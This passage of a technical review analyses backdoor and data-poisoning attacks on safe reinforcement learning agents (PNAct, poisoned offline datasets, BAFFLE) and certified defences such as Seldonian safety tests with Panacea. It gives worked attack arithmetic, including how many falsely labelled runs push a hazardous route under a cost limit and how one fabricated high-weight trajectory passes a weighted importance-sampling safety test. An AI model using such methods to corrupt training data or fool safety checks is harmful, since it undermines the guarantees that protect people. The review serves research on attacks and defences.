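| Ant | 23.1 | 23.5 | 20.0 | 33.1 | 47.8 |

The trigger arrangement of vases raised the cost for five safe teachers and lowered it for four. The largest change was 3.2, and the average was almost exactly zero. The students' cost rose by 13 to 19 on average, so the vases alone do not explain the overall result.

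Some individual students compare less favourably. The Car robot's PPO-Lagrangian teacher had a cost of 32.2 with random vases and 30.6 in the trigger arrangement. Its students at $n = 15$, 20 and 25 had triggered costs of 28.7, 28.6 and 30.2. All three count as successful backdoors because their clean costs were lower than the teacher's, but with the trigger present they were no more dangerous than the safe policy they had learned from.

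The Ant student with a TRPO-Lagrangian teacher at $n = 20$ is another doubtful case. Its triggered cost was 25.5, compared with 24.6 for the teacher in the same arrangement, a difference that chance could easily explain. If we again treat the spreads as standard deviations, 24 of the 40 successful students had a triggered cost more than two standard errors above both the limit and their safe teacher's cost with the trigger. This is still good evidence that the method can work, but the success rate is lower than 40 out of 45.

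The vase arrangement also affected the Ant robot's reward. The unsafe teacher's reward rose from 53.8 with random vases to 88.9 with the trigger arrangement, and the rewards of all three safe teachers rose too. An easier arena would help an Ant student meet the reward condition of the stealthiness test whether or not its backdoor was well hidden.

Guo and colleagues claim that the attack is hard to detect because it does not affect the agent's rewards. In clean episodes, however, the students earned about 12% less than their safe teachers on average. A client without the teacher for comparison would probably not notice the drop. In triggered episodes the reward usually rose, sometimes sharply. For the Ant student with a PPO-Lagrangian teacher at $n = 5$, it tripled from 13.3 to 40.6, while the teacher's reward rose only from 13.2 to 14.3. Such a rise is expected when a student copies a tempting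 policy, and an operator who investigates sudden improvements might notice it.

### Unexpectedly low costs in clean episodes

Four of the nine safe teachers exceeded the cost limit in clean episodes, with costs between 26.2 and 32.2, but 19 of their 20 students (five per teacher) stayed within it. A pure imitator would normally inherit its teacher's violations. The students' clean cost, averaged over the five intervals, was lower than the teacher's for eight of the nine combinations of robot and teacher. Guo and colleagues suggest that the negative actions further constrain the cost.

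The overshoot in the action loss could explain the lower costs and lower rewards in clean episodes. Suppose that near a hazard the safe teacher steers 0.3 to the left with a forward force of 0.4, while the unsafe teacher drives straight ahead with a force of 1. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the ideal clean student steers 0.4 to the left with a force of 0.2. It turns more sharply and drives more slowly than the safe teacher, so it would probably spend less time in hazards but take longer to reach the goal.

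This explanation is an inference from the formula, and the evidence for it is mixed. The roles are reversed in triggered episodes, so the student should behave less safely than the unsafe teacher. But only two of the 45 students had a higher triggered cost than the unsafe teacher in the same arrangement. The limited range of commands could explain part of this, because a student cannot overshoot a teacher that is already at full power. Incomplete learning from the few triggered episodes could explain more of it.

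The Point robot's PPO-Lagrangian teacher is an exception even in clean episodes, where its students averaged a cost of 19.2, compared with the teacher's 17.7. Overshoot also doesn't necessarily make a robot safer, because turning too sharply away from one hazard can lead it into another.

The students' lower clean cost may also have a simpler explanation. Squared error trains the student to output the average of the teacher's actions. If the teacher acted randomly during testing and the student did not, the student would move more steadily and might avoid hazards more reliably, even without negative actions. Training students with $\lambda = 1$ would test this. If their clean cost rose to the teacher's level, the negative actions would be the likely cause of the difference. The main paper does not report such a test.

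### Generality compared with the logic-based attack

Guo and colleagues present PNAct as more general than the attack by Jiang and colleagues on agents trained from signal temporal logic. They claim that PNAct needs no extra design for each scenario, whereas the earlier attack needs a program to interpret logical rules and a new rule for each scenario. They also expect the earlier attack to work poorly in complex, high-dimensional or random environments, because rules are hard to define and check there and the computation is heavy.

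The objection about rules is partly right. Many safe agents learn from a cost signal and have no logical rule, so an attacker would have to write one, while PNAct needs only the reward and cost that such an agent already uses. But the agents that Jiang and colleagues attacked had been trained with a logical rule and a program to interpret it, so the attacker only had to reverse the rule.

PNAct requires some design work for each scenario. The attacker has to train two teachers and choose a trigger that the robot can perceive. A cross of vases, for example, works only in an arena that contains vases. With the standard sensors, the robot perceives them through 16 lidar readings that change as it moves, so the student has to recognise the same cross from many positions. The method also requires a task on which an agent that ignores cost would exceed the limit, because otherwise there is no unsafe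 teacher to copy.

Guo and colleagues tested three robots and three safe learning algorithms on one task, while Jiang and colleagues tested one robot and three learning algorithms on four tasks. PNAct's results with the Ant robot are the best evidence that the attack can handle a more complex body, but Ant also had the most failures and the smallest average increase in cost. Neither study ran both attacks on the same agents, so there is no direct evidence that one works better in complex environments.

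The argument about computing costs is weak. Jiang and colleagues ran all their experiments on a machine with one desktop processor and 16 GB of memory. Their attack tampers with one training run, while PNAct requires three.

Work on simulated driving also casts doubt on the claim that logic-based attacks are confined to simple settings. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) reports that its backdoor remained effective at three levels of difficulty against a learner that imitated only low-cost trajectories. This shows that temporal logic can be useful to an attacker in a more complex environment, but not that the method of Jiang and colleagues would work there, since this is a different attack on agents trained from recorded data.

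PNAct requires more access than the logic-based attack, because its attacker must control the loss function and deliver the finished network. The logic-based attack only alters signals during training, so the supplier of a tampered simulator could use it, but not PNAct, against a client who does all the training in-house.

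## Poisoned datasets in offline safe reinforcement learning

Unlike PNAct's attacker, someone who contributes recordings to a shared dataset does not access the learner. But an offline learner never tries a route itself, so if a contributor labels a run through a hazard as free of cost, only honest recordings of similar runs can provide evidence that the label is wrong.

### How a false cost label reaches the policy

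Most offline safe methods train a cost critic. As with PNAct's critics, its target at each step is the cost (here the recorded label) plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Training minimises the squared error, so if several recordings contain the same state and action, the estimate settles at the average of their targets. A run with a cost label of zero at every step lowers that average. Because each target includes the next state's estimate, the error spreads backwards to the point where the robot chose its route. The policy then treats the hazardous route as within the cost limit.

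Suppose the yard's owner has 1,000 recorded crossings. An attacker supplied 50 of them, all on the short route and all labelled with zero cost. Of the 950 honest crossings, 30 took the short route at a cost of 40, and 920 took the detour. The recorded mean cost of the short route is

$$\frac{30 \cdot 40 + 50 \cdot 0}{80} = 15.$$

This is below the limit of 25, so the learner takes the short route every time, at a real cost of 40. The attacker supplied only 5% of the dataset.

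If a share $q$ of the short-route runs carries the false label, the recorded mean is $40(1-q)$, which reaches 25 at $q = 37.5\%$. With 30 clean short-route runs, reaching that share takes only 18 poisoned ones, which is less than 2% of the dataset. If the dataset instead contained 400 clean short-route runs, the same 50 poisoned ones would lower the mean only to 35.6. The learner would then take the short route in 65% of episodes, compared with 57% without poisoning, for a real cost of 27.9. The share of poison among similar trajectories therefore matters more than its share of the whole dataset. A dataset whose owner avoided hazards is easier to poison because it contains few clean records of the cost of hazards.

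This reasoning applies to learners that search the data for the most rewarding behaviour that looks safe. An algorithm that imitated every run labelled as within the limit would discard the 30 honest short-route runs and keep the 50 poisoned ones. It would take the short route in 50 of 970 episodes, for an average real cost of 6.8. An imitator's average real cost therefore depends on the poisoned runs' share of the whole dataset.

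Mislabelled runs can also arise without an attacker. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of such errors by giving 1%, 5% or 10% of the high-cost trajectories a low cost and a high reward. Several algorithms performed much worse. On the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, CPQ (constraints-penalised Q-learning) lost much of its reward and incurred more cost. Averaging alone does not explain a large effect, because relabelling 10% of the short-route runs in an unpoisoned yard would leave their mean cost at 36. But a network that can tell individual runs apart may favour the mislabelled ones, and their false rewards make this more likely.

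Liu and colleagues consider inaccurate cost estimates the main difficulty for offline safe methods of this type. An ordinary agent can usually tolerate a small bias in its value estimates, but with a cost limit, a slight underestimate of the cost can remove the safety penalty almost entirely, and an overestimate can make the agent too cautious to do its task.

### Three attacks on recorded datasets

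To test their defence *Safe-RULE*, Jiang and colleagues deliberately poisoned datasets for four tasks. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train an adversarial policy in the simulator for a million steps. It maximises cost in the Max Cost attack, reward in Max Reward, and negative reward in Min Reward.
2. Run this policy and select the trajectories that best achieve its aim.
3. Set the cost label to zero and the reward label to a high value.
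4. Add the trajectories to the honest dataset, at a poisoning rate of 5% or 15%.

The attacker needs a copy of the environment but no access to the learner. Max Reward comes closest to testing false cost labels alone, because the attacker hides the cost of its trajectories but their high rewards are real. Max Cost trajectories may earn very little, so their reward labels can be false as well.

The description of Min Reward is inconsistent. Its trajectories also receive high reward labels in the main text, but low ones in the appendix. This matters because a learner gains little from copying behaviour that the dataset labels as safe but unrewarding.

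Jiang and colleagues trained four algorithms on the poisoned data. BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag add a Lagrange multiplier to two offline methods that keep the policy close to the recorded actions. CPQ counts estimated reward only for actions whose estimated cost is within the limit. COptiDICE learns how much weight to give each recorded action when imitating it, and has no critics of the usual kind.

The table shows costs under Max Cost, first at 5% poisoning and then at 15%. The cost limit is 10.

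| Algorithm | PointGoal | CarCircle | AntVelocity | PointPush |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ-Lag | 31.1, 69.0 | 88.8, 136.2 | 50.8, 74.2 | 35.7, 14.5 |
| CPQ | 42.1, 42.1 | 52.4, 195.9 | 0.0, 0.0 | 3.5, 0.0 |
| BEAR-Lag | 208.0, 262.1 | 64.6, 94.1 | 101.3, 520.3 | 31.5, 95.6 |
| COptiDICE | 64.3, 45.3 | 94.1, 90.7 | 108.0, 39.8 | 31.5, 37.7 |

Across all three attacks, 77 of the 96 poisoned policies exceeded the limit. Max Cost produced 28 of these violations, Max Reward 25 and Min Reward 24. All 24 COptiDICE policies exceeded the limit, compared with 10 of the 24 CPQ policies.

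Max Cost did not always produce a tempting policy. On PointGoal, the two BEAR-Lag policies had costs of 208 and 262 but rewards of only 0.0 and 1.0. The robots spent much of their time in hazards and made almost no progress towards the goal, as one would expect from copying trajectories that look rewarding only because of their labels.

### Comparison with clean data

Judging these costs requires knowing the same algorithms' costs on unpoisoned data. Jiang and colleagues show the costs of clean policies in bar charts but not in their tables. The closest numerical results come from Liu and colleagues, who trained the same four algorithms on unpoisoned data. They divided each cost by the limit and averaged the results over three limits: 20, 40 and 80 for the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, and 10, 20 and 40 for tasks built on another simulator, Bullet. A value above 1 is a violation.

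| Algorithm | PointGoal, easier and harder | CarCircle (Bullet) | AntVelocity | PointPush, easier and harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ-Lag | 0.98, 3.18 | 1.89 | 4.15 | 0.86, 0.99 |
| CPQ | 0.35, 1.31 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.83, 1.04 |
| BEAR-Lag | 1.18, 3.11 | 2.18 | 0.00 | 0.79, 0.89 |
| COptiDICE | 1.66, 1.92 | 3.14 | 3.28 | 0.83, 1.18 |

Many of these policies were unsafe before the data was poisoned, so a count of 77 violations greatly overstates the effect of the poisoning. For BCQ-Lag on AntVelocity, a value of 4.15 corresponds to a cost of roughly 142 per episode, if the cost was about the same at all three limits. That is more than any of the six poisoned BCQ-Lag policies incurred on this task.

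On CarCircle, the same calculation gives BCQ-Lag a clean cost of about 32, so the poisoned costs of 88.8 and 136.2 look like a real increase. This assumes that both studies used the Bullet version, the only one in the collection called simply CarCircle. But Jiang and colleagues describe all their tasks as Safety-Gymnasium tasks, and in the two Safety-Gymnasium versions, BCQ-Lag's clean cost was already 5.25 and 6.58 times the limit.

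The CPQ results on CarCircle are stronger evidence because they don't depend on this comparison. With Max Reward poison, CPQ had zero cost at both poisoning rates and still earned rewards of 285 and 365, so it could do this task safely. With Max Cost poison, its cost was 52.4 at 5% and 195.9 at 15%.

No experiment adds the same adversarial trajectories with their true labels. Such a control would separate the effect of the false labels from the effect of the unusual behaviour.

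### Why more poison sometimes lowers the cost

When the poisoning rate rose from 5% to 15%, cost increased in 21 of the 48 comparisons, decreased in 21 and stayed the same in six. The most likely explanation for many of the decreases is that heavier poisoning left the robot less able to do its task, so it met fewer hazards. Reward also fell in 18 of the 21 cases where cost fell, but in only 11 of the 21 where cost rose. For BCQ-Lag on PointPush under Max Cost, for example, cost fell from 35.7 to 14.5 while reward fell from 4.3 to −0.8. Decreases in cost were most common under Min Reward, whose trajectories demonstrate failure, occurring in ten of 16 comparisons.

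On AntVelocity, a small change in speed can also make a large difference to cost, because a robot running just above the speed limit incurs a cost at nearly every step, while one running just below it incurs none. Under Min Reward, BCQ-Lag's cost fell from 123.9 to 5.1 while its reward fell by only 4%. Liu and colleagues' results on clean data show the same sensitivity. A policy that imitated all the Ant recordings had a cost of 3.72 times the cost limit, compared with 0.29 times for one that imitated only the safe recordings. Both earned a normalised reward of 0.98.

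Chance may explain much of the remaining irregularity. Jiang and colleagues report no measure of spread and no repeated training runs, so a difference in results between two poisoning rates could also come from a different random seed.

The useless Ant policy mentioned earlier, with zero cost and a reward near −3,000, came from CPQ, which failed in this way in all six poisoned runs on AntVelocity. The poison probably didn't cause the failure, because Liu and colleagues also measured zero cost for CPQ on clean data, with a normalised reward of −1.01 on a scale where good policies score about 1. One possible cause is that CPQ overestimates cost. It ignores the reward of any action that appears to exceed the limit, so if every action appears unsafe, it has no reward left to optimise.

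BEAR-Lag failed in the same way on clean data, but with 15% Max Cost poison it earned a reward of 2,738 at a cost of 520. Training on this task appears unstable with or without poison, so a defence that restores CPQ's reward may be fixing an ordinary training failure.

### Attacks on ordinary offline agents

Most research on poisoned offline data concerns ordinary reinforcement learning agents rather than safe ones. *BAFFLE* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022) planted backdoors in ordinary agents by altering only the dataset. The attacker needs no access to the environment or the training process.

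The main difficulty is finding a harmful action for each situation. Lowering the reward on triggered steps would discourage the recorded action without teaching the agent a harmful one. Actions with low recorded rewards are not necessarily harmful either, because the data usually comes from a reasonably competent policy. Gong and colleagues therefore train a second agent on the same dataset to minimise its return. They then add the trigger to recorded observations, replace the recorded actions with the ones this agent would choose, and assign high rewards.

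One study tested nine offline algorithms on three robot-control tasks and one driving task, with 10% of the data poisoned. Without the trigger, performance fell by only 3.4% on average. When the trigger was present for 20 consecutive time steps, about 5% of an episode, returns fell by 63.2%, 53.9% and 64.7% on the robot tasks and by 47.4% on the driving task. The same number of triggered steps did less damage when the attacker spread them out. Fine-tuning on clean data barely helped, improving triggered performance by at most 8.1% on any task and slightly worsening it on one.

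An attacker could adapt this method to safe agents by training the second agent to maximise cost and labelling the triggered steps with zero cost. The yard example suggests that a backdoor would need less poisoned data than a general attack. Honest recordings never contain the trigger, so every run with the trigger is poisoned and no honest label contradicts the false ones. The learner would still have to pick up the trigger from few examples. The *BAFFLE* experiments had no cost signal, so they do not test this attack.

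*Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Man and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that removes information instead of adding false examples. The attacker groups similar state-action pairs into clusters, represents each stretch of behaviour as a sequence of clusters, and finds the rarest sequences. The attacker then changes the data slightly to make these sequences resemble common ones.

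The argument for this attack rests on coverage, meaning how well the data represent the situations that the learned policy will encounter. Let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be how often a policy visits a state-action pair and $\mu(s,a)$ how often the pair occurs in the data. The worst-case ratio is

$$C = \sup_{s,a} \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}.$$

For a sequence of $l$ steps, the corresponding ratio can be as large as $C^l$, so the upper bound on the value error grows exponentially with $l$. Actual errors may be far smaller than this bound, but in the experiments, changing 1% of the data by 5% in magnitude reduced the performance of ordinary agents by 90%.

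In a safe agent's dataset, the rare sequences might be the ones that show a hazard's cost. In the yard, these are the 30 honest short-route runs. An attacker who disguised 20 of them as detours would need only six poisoned runs against the remaining ten to lower the recorded mean to 25. Hiding honest evidence and adding false labels could therefore reinforce each other, although Zhou and colleagues studied only reward.

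Qiu, Zhao and Li (2025), in *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ask how an attacker should distribute a limited amount of change. They measure a sample's importance by its temporal-difference error $\delta_i$, the gap between the critic's estimate and its target. If $\epsilon_i$ is the size of the change to sample $i$, the attacker solves

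$$\max_{\epsilon} \sum_i |\delta_i|\,\epsilon_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i \epsilon_i^2 \leq B,$$

where $B$ is the total budget. The solution makes each change proportional to $|\delta_i|$.

On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot task, the attack reduced the return of CQL, an ordinary algorithm, from 3,718 to 681 in its most damaging setting. Random noise reduced it only to 3,152. Another attack, which also chose samples with large errors but limited the change to each sample separately, reduced it to 929. Qiu and colleagues state that their method does more damage than this other attack in every configuration, but in one CQL setting the other attack reduced the return to 859 and theirs to 924. Another algorithm, IQL, was harder to attack and lost at most 32.7% of its return.

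A cost critic also has temporal-difference errors, so an attacker could use the same rule to target the steps where cost estimates are least settled. The experiments measured only return, so it remains unknown whether this would make an agent exceed its cost limit.

### Tolerance of wrong rewards and wrong costs

Offline learners can be insensitive to wrong rewards. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 ordinary agents, many on datasets in which every reward was zero, random or the negative of the true reward. On a one-legged hopping robot, agents trained with wrong rewards often outperformed both the policy that collected the data and a policy trained to imitate it. They also stayed upright for longer, although the false rewards did not encourage this.

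The explanation is that offline algorithms are pessimistic. They avoid actions that lead to situations missing from the data, because they cannot estimate what would happen there. Li and colleagues proved that a sufficiently pessimistic learner behaves approximately as if it had a constraint with the cost

$$c_\mu(s,a) = \mathbb{1}\big[\mu(s,a) = 0\big],$$

which is 1 for any state-action pair outside the data. They call this tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct. It leads to good behaviour if the data mostly show good behaviour. In the hopping recordings, an episode ended when the robot fell, so long trajectories tended to be good ones.

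Without such a bias in the data, the tolerance of wrong rewards largely disappeared. On the half-cheetah task, where all trajectories had the same length, agents trained with wrong rewards in most cases at best roughly matched an imitator. Datasets that mixed several behaviours also required better rewards, because agents could stay within the data in many ways, some of which were poor.

These false rewards were arbitrary, but an attacker can choose them to fit the data. *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack Against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gumaste and Singh, 2024) describes such an attack. Because a pessimistic learner will stick to behaviour in the dataset, the attack finds good and bad policies that the data already cover and changes the rewards so that the bad ones appear better. It was effective against several ordinary offline algorithms in most of the paper's tests.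 Pessimism restricts which policies an attacker can promote, but it does not protect a learner whose dataset includes bad ones.

The survival instinct can also keep an agent safe. Li and colleagues proved that if the data cover only safe states, and some safe policy stays within them, the learned policy will very probably visit only safe states, whatever rewards the data contain. To test this, they deleted every step with a non-zero cost from Safety-Gymnasium recordings and trained ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. The agents performed about as well as the best specialised safe methods and generally had low costs, except on the Circle tasks.

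This protection does not cover unsafe behaviour with false cost labels, because the filter uses the labels to decide which steps to delete. In the poisoned yard, it would delete the hazard steps from the 30 honest short-route runs and leave all 50 poisoned runs intact. An agent that stayed within the remaining data could still drive through the hazard.

If the clean data contain no unsafe states, an attacker who can only lower cost labels has none to mislabel as safe. But an attacker who can add trajectories can also add unsafe states, as Jiang and colleagues did in their Max Cost attack. Many benchmark datasets already include unsafe states. Liu and colleagues collected data with policies trained under different cost limits, then filtered the data to keep a wide range of rewards and costs. This variety helps a learner compare reward with cost, but it also weakens the protection that the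 survival instinct provides.

A direct test would keep the trajectories and rewards unchanged and replace the costs with zeros, random values or reversed labels. None of these studies includes one. The closest is the relabelling test by Liu and colleagues, where CPQ's poor results suggest that some safe learners have little tolerance for wrong costs, but that test also changed the rewards.

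## Safety guarantees when training data are corrupted

Some learning algorithms come with a formal guarantee, for example that a new policy is at least as good as the old one with 95% probability. The proofs usually assume that nobody has tampered with the training data. A few newer results allow limited tampering, but those for offline learning bound the reward or guarantee that individual actions stay the same, and do not bound the safety cost.

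### The high-confidence safety test

Seldonian algorithms replace an existing policy only if the recorded data give enough confidence that the replacement is no worse. Ozisik and Thomas (2020), in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, examined what happens to this guarantee when some of the data are false. If $\pi_b$ is the baseline policy that produced the recordings and $\pi$ is the policy that the algorithm returns, the guarantee is

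$$\Pr\big(J(\pi) \geq J(\pi_b)\big) \geq 1 - \delta,$$

where $J$ is the expected return, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\delta$ is typically 0.05 or 0.01. The user can define the return so that it measures safety, and earlier versions let the user choose the threshold. One could therefore express a cost limit this way, although Ozisik and Thomas did not test one.

The guarantee depends on a safety test with three steps:

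1. Estimate the return of the new policy $\pi_e$ from recordings of the baseline.
2. Subtract a margin for chance to obtain a lower confidence bound.
3. Accept $\pi_e$ if the lower bound is at least $J(\pi_b)$, and otherwise keep the baseline.

The test can work well on uncorrupted data. In *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an algorithm of this kind adjusted insulin doses for a simulated diabetes patient and never returned a policy that made low blood sugar more common, though there was a slight delay before it proposed any change. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies such a test to language models, and its algorithm returns "No Solution Found" if a model fails.

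### How one false trajectory passes the test

The recordings show what happened under the baseline, so the first step has to correct for the different choices of the new policy. Importance sampling multiplies the return $g_i$ of each recorded trajectory by a weight,

$$w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

which is large if the new policy is much more likely than the baseline to behave that way. The average of $w_i g_i$ is an unbiased estimate of $J(\pi_e)$. The lower bound on it, from the Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality, is

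$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i g_i \;-\; b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of trajectories and $b$ is the largest possible value of $w_i g_i$.

Suppose a task has three steps, and at each step the new policy takes a certain action with probability 0.9, compared with 0.1 for the baseline. A trajectory with this action at every step has a weight of $9^3 = 729$. Suppose also that the new policy's true return is 0.2, the baseline's is 0.3, and 1,500 honest trajectories give an accurate estimate of 0.2. An attacker adds one made-up trajectory with a weight of 729 and a return of 1. The estimate rises to

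$$\frac{1500 \cdot 0.2 + 729}{1501} \approx 0.69.$$

The new policy now appears more than twice as good as the baseline. It still fails the test, because $b$ is also 729 and the margin for chance is about 23. With a margin that large, the test would reject almost any policy.

In practice, safety tests are more likely to use weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$. The estimate cannot exceed 1, so the margin shrinks to about 0.03. The weights of the genuine trajectories sum to 1,500 on average, and adding the false trajectory makes the estimate $1029/2229 \approx 0.46$. The lower bound is then 0.43, so the test accepts a policy that is worse than the baseline.

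Longer tasks are more vulnerable because the weights are multiplied together across steps. With ten steps instead of three, the largest weight would be about 3.5 billion. The attacker's best strategy is to find the state and action with the highest ratio of probabilities, repeat them for the whole trajectory and claim the maximum return. The attacker can fabricate this trajectory without a real robot or patient, and a user who does not know the environment's dynamics cannot easily tell it from a rare real event.

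### α-security and Panacea

To measure this weakness, Ozisik and Thomas ask how much higher the threshold would have to be to restore the guarantee. A test is α-secure against $k$ added trajectories if, for a policy that is worse than the baseline, every possible attack leaves

$$\Pr\big(\text{the test accepts } \pi_e \text{ with threshold } J(\pi_b) + \alpha\big) < \delta.$$

The smallest sufficient $\alpha$ is the most that the attacker can raise the lower bound. For ordinary importance sampling, with $i^*$ as the largest possible weight, a safe upper estimate is

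$$\alpha' = i^*\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2(n+k)}} + \frac{k}{n+k}\right).$$

In the three-step example, $\alpha'$ is about 0.49 for a single false trajectory. For weighted importance sampling, $\alpha'$ is about 1, which is the whole range of returns. Weighted importance sampling does not strictly satisfy the original guarantee even on clean data, so the definition for this estimator requires only that the attack not make acceptance more likely.

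Their algorithm, Panacea, limits the damage by capping every weight at $c$. The user chooses $\alpha$ and states the largest number of false trajectories the data might contain. Panacea then computes $c$ from the formula above, with $c$ in place of $i^*$. If the threshold stays at $J(\pi_b)$, an accepted policy can be worse than the baseline by at most $\alpha$, except with probability $\delta$.

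The experiments used two tasks. In the first, an agent crosses a 3 × 3 grid, and the baseline's return is 0.797 compared with 0.728 for the new policy. In the second, a policy sets two parameters of an insulin calculator for a simulated patient, and the baseline's return is 0.218 compared with 0.145 for the new policy. The new policy is worse in both tasks, so the correct decision is to reject it. The table shows how many false trajectories Ozisik and Thomas had to add to 1,500 honest ones before the average lower bound exceeded the baseline's return. They added at most about 150, and always gave Panacea the true number.

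| Weighting | Protection | Diabetes | Grid-world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 49 | 49 |
| Ordinary | Panacea, α = 5 | 49 | 50 |
| Ordinary | Panacea, α = 1 | 53 | 55 |
| Ordinary | Panacea, α = 0.5 | 59 | 68 |
| Ordinary | Panacea, α = 0.1 | Never | Never |
| Weighted | None | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted | Panacea, α = 1 | 1 | Never |
| Weighted | Panacea, α = 0.5 or 0.01 | 65 | Never |

The number 49 follows from the margin for chance. When the largest weight is very large, the attack succeeds once $k/(n+k)$ exceeds $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2(n+k))}$. For $n = 1500$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this first happens at $k = 49$, which explains why two very different tasks gave the same result. Ordinary importance sampling therefore appears robust because the margin is so wide that the test is hardly usable.

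Panacea's results with weighted importance sampling are less impressive than they look. There the cap is

$$c = \frac{i_{\min}(\alpha - A)}{k(1 - \alpha + A)},$$

where $i_{\min}$ is the smallest possible weight and $A$ is the small difference between the two square roots above. For any $\alpha$ up to 0.5, $c$ is below $i_{\min}$. If Panacea caps the weights before normalising them, as its description suggests, all trajectories end up with equal weights. The estimate is then just the average return in the recordings, whatever the new policy is. This would explain why the result is the same for $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.01$. The same reasoning predicts that the attack succeeds after 62 false trajectories on the diabetes task and about 250 on the grid, which fits the table reasonably well. But on honest data such a test would reject nearly every improvement too, because the average return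 under the baseline, minus a margin, almost never reaches the baseline's return.

Reviewers for NeurIPS, which published the study, also objected that a user may have no realistic way to put an upper limit on the number of false trajectories, and that the analysis does not cover attacks on the data the algorithm uses to choose the new policy. Ozisik and Thomas reply in the paper that such attacks could make bad candidate policies more frequent but would not change the security of the test.

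### Bounds that grow with the amount of corruption

A separate line of theory concerns agents that learn by interacting with a constrained decision process whose rewards and costs may change between episodes, even adversarially. The learner aims to earn nearly as much reward as the best fixed policy that satisfies the constraint on average, and to rarely exceed the cost limit. A proof from 2009 shows that no algorithm can always achieve both goals if an adversary chooses the costs freely. According to *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025), this impossibility result holds even for problems with a single state.

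Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints*, avoid this all-or-nothing result by measuring how much the rewards and costs change. Over $T$ episodes, with policy $\pi_t$ in episode $t$, the two losses are

$$R_T = T \cdot \text{OPT} - \sum_{t=1}^{T} J_{r_t}(\pi_t), \qquad V_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max\big(0,\; J_{c_t}(\pi_t) - \kappa\big).$$

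The regret $R_T$ is the reward lost relative to OPT, the average reward per episode of the best fixed policy. The violation $V_T$ adds up the expected cost above the limit $\kappa$. A cautious episode cannot cancel a dangerous one, just as avoiding one collision does not repair an earlier crash. The corruption of the costs is

$$C_c = \min_{c} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big\lVert \mathbb{E}[c_t] - c \big\rVert_1,$$

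the total distance between each episode's mean costs and the single cost function $c$ that fits them best. The corruption of the rewards, $C_r$, has the same form, and $C$ is the larger of the two. The main result is that, with high probability,

$$R_T \text{ and } V_T \text{ are both of order } \sqrt{T} + C,$$

apart from logarithms and factors that depend on the size of the problem.

If the learner knows $C$, it widens its confidence intervals for rewards and costs accordingly. If it doesn't know $C$, a master algorithm runs several copies of the learner, each with a different guess for $C$ (2, 4, 8 and so on), and learns which copy to follow. This version needs a policy whose cost is strictly below the limit, and a lower bound on the gap.

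Averaged over episodes, the $\sqrt{T}$ term becomes negligible as training continues, but the corruption term may not. If an attacker changes one cost by 1 unit in 1% of episodes, $C$ is $0.01T$, and the bound still allows an average excess proportional to that 1% however long training lasts. The bound is also far too loose to certify a particular agent. With 100 states, 4 actions, 10,000 episodes of 10 steps, and a cost of at most 1 unit per step, the total cost cannot exceed 100,000. The first term of the full formula is about 850,000 even without corruption, if its hidden constant is taken to be 1.

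For poisoned training, the most important assumption is that the learner sees the cost of each state and action it visits, and that $V_T$ counts those same costs. The theorem therefore applies to an environment that really changes, not to a false record of a fixed one. If an attacker records the same false cost for the yard's short route in every episode, the recorded costs never change, so the corruption is zero and the bound does not cover the true violation.

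To extend the bound to false cost labels, let $F$ be the total difference between true and recorded costs over all episodes. The true violation is at most $V_T + F$. If the true costs are fixed and the rewards are not falsified, $C$ is at most $F$, so the true violation is of order $\sqrt{T} + F$. This bound protects against occasional false labels but not against the same falsification repeated in every episode, because $F$ then grows in proportion to $T$.

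The 2024 bound also becomes useless if an attacker heavily changes only the rewards, because $C$ counts changes to both rewards and constraints. Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026), in *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*, remove this weakness for multi-armed bandits, which are decision problems without states. Their version of $C$ counts only changes to the constraints. If the costs are stable and uncorrupted, regret and violation are both of order $\sqrt{T}$ however the rewards change. This agrees with the yard example, where true cost labels gave an ideal learner some protection against false rewards.

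If the learner observes the costs of all actions after each round, the regret and violation bounds are both of order $\sqrt{T} + C$. If it observes only the cost of the action it took, the violation bound stays the same but the regret bound becomes $\sqrt{T} + C\sqrt{T}$. With $T = 10{,}000$ rounds and corruption $C = 100$, the violation bound is still about 200, but the regret bound exceeds 10,000 and no longer guarantees any reward. The learner may miss a good action because false costs keep it from trying that action often enough.

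Two papers from October 2026 make different trade-offs. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) achieves regret and violation of order $\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ episodes with adversarial rewards and constraints, but the learner must receive full information after each episode. Given the 2009 proof, its regret presumably compares the learner with a more restricted set of policies. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) allows adversarial rewards but draws constraint costs from a fixed distribution, and its learner starts from a policy already known to be strictly safe.

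### Certificates for offline learners

For an agent trained on a fixed dataset, a certificate can state how many poisoned trajectories a decision would survive. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *COPA*, presented the first such method for offline reinforcement learning:

1. A hash function assigns each trajectory to one of $u$ parts, based only on the trajectory's own content.
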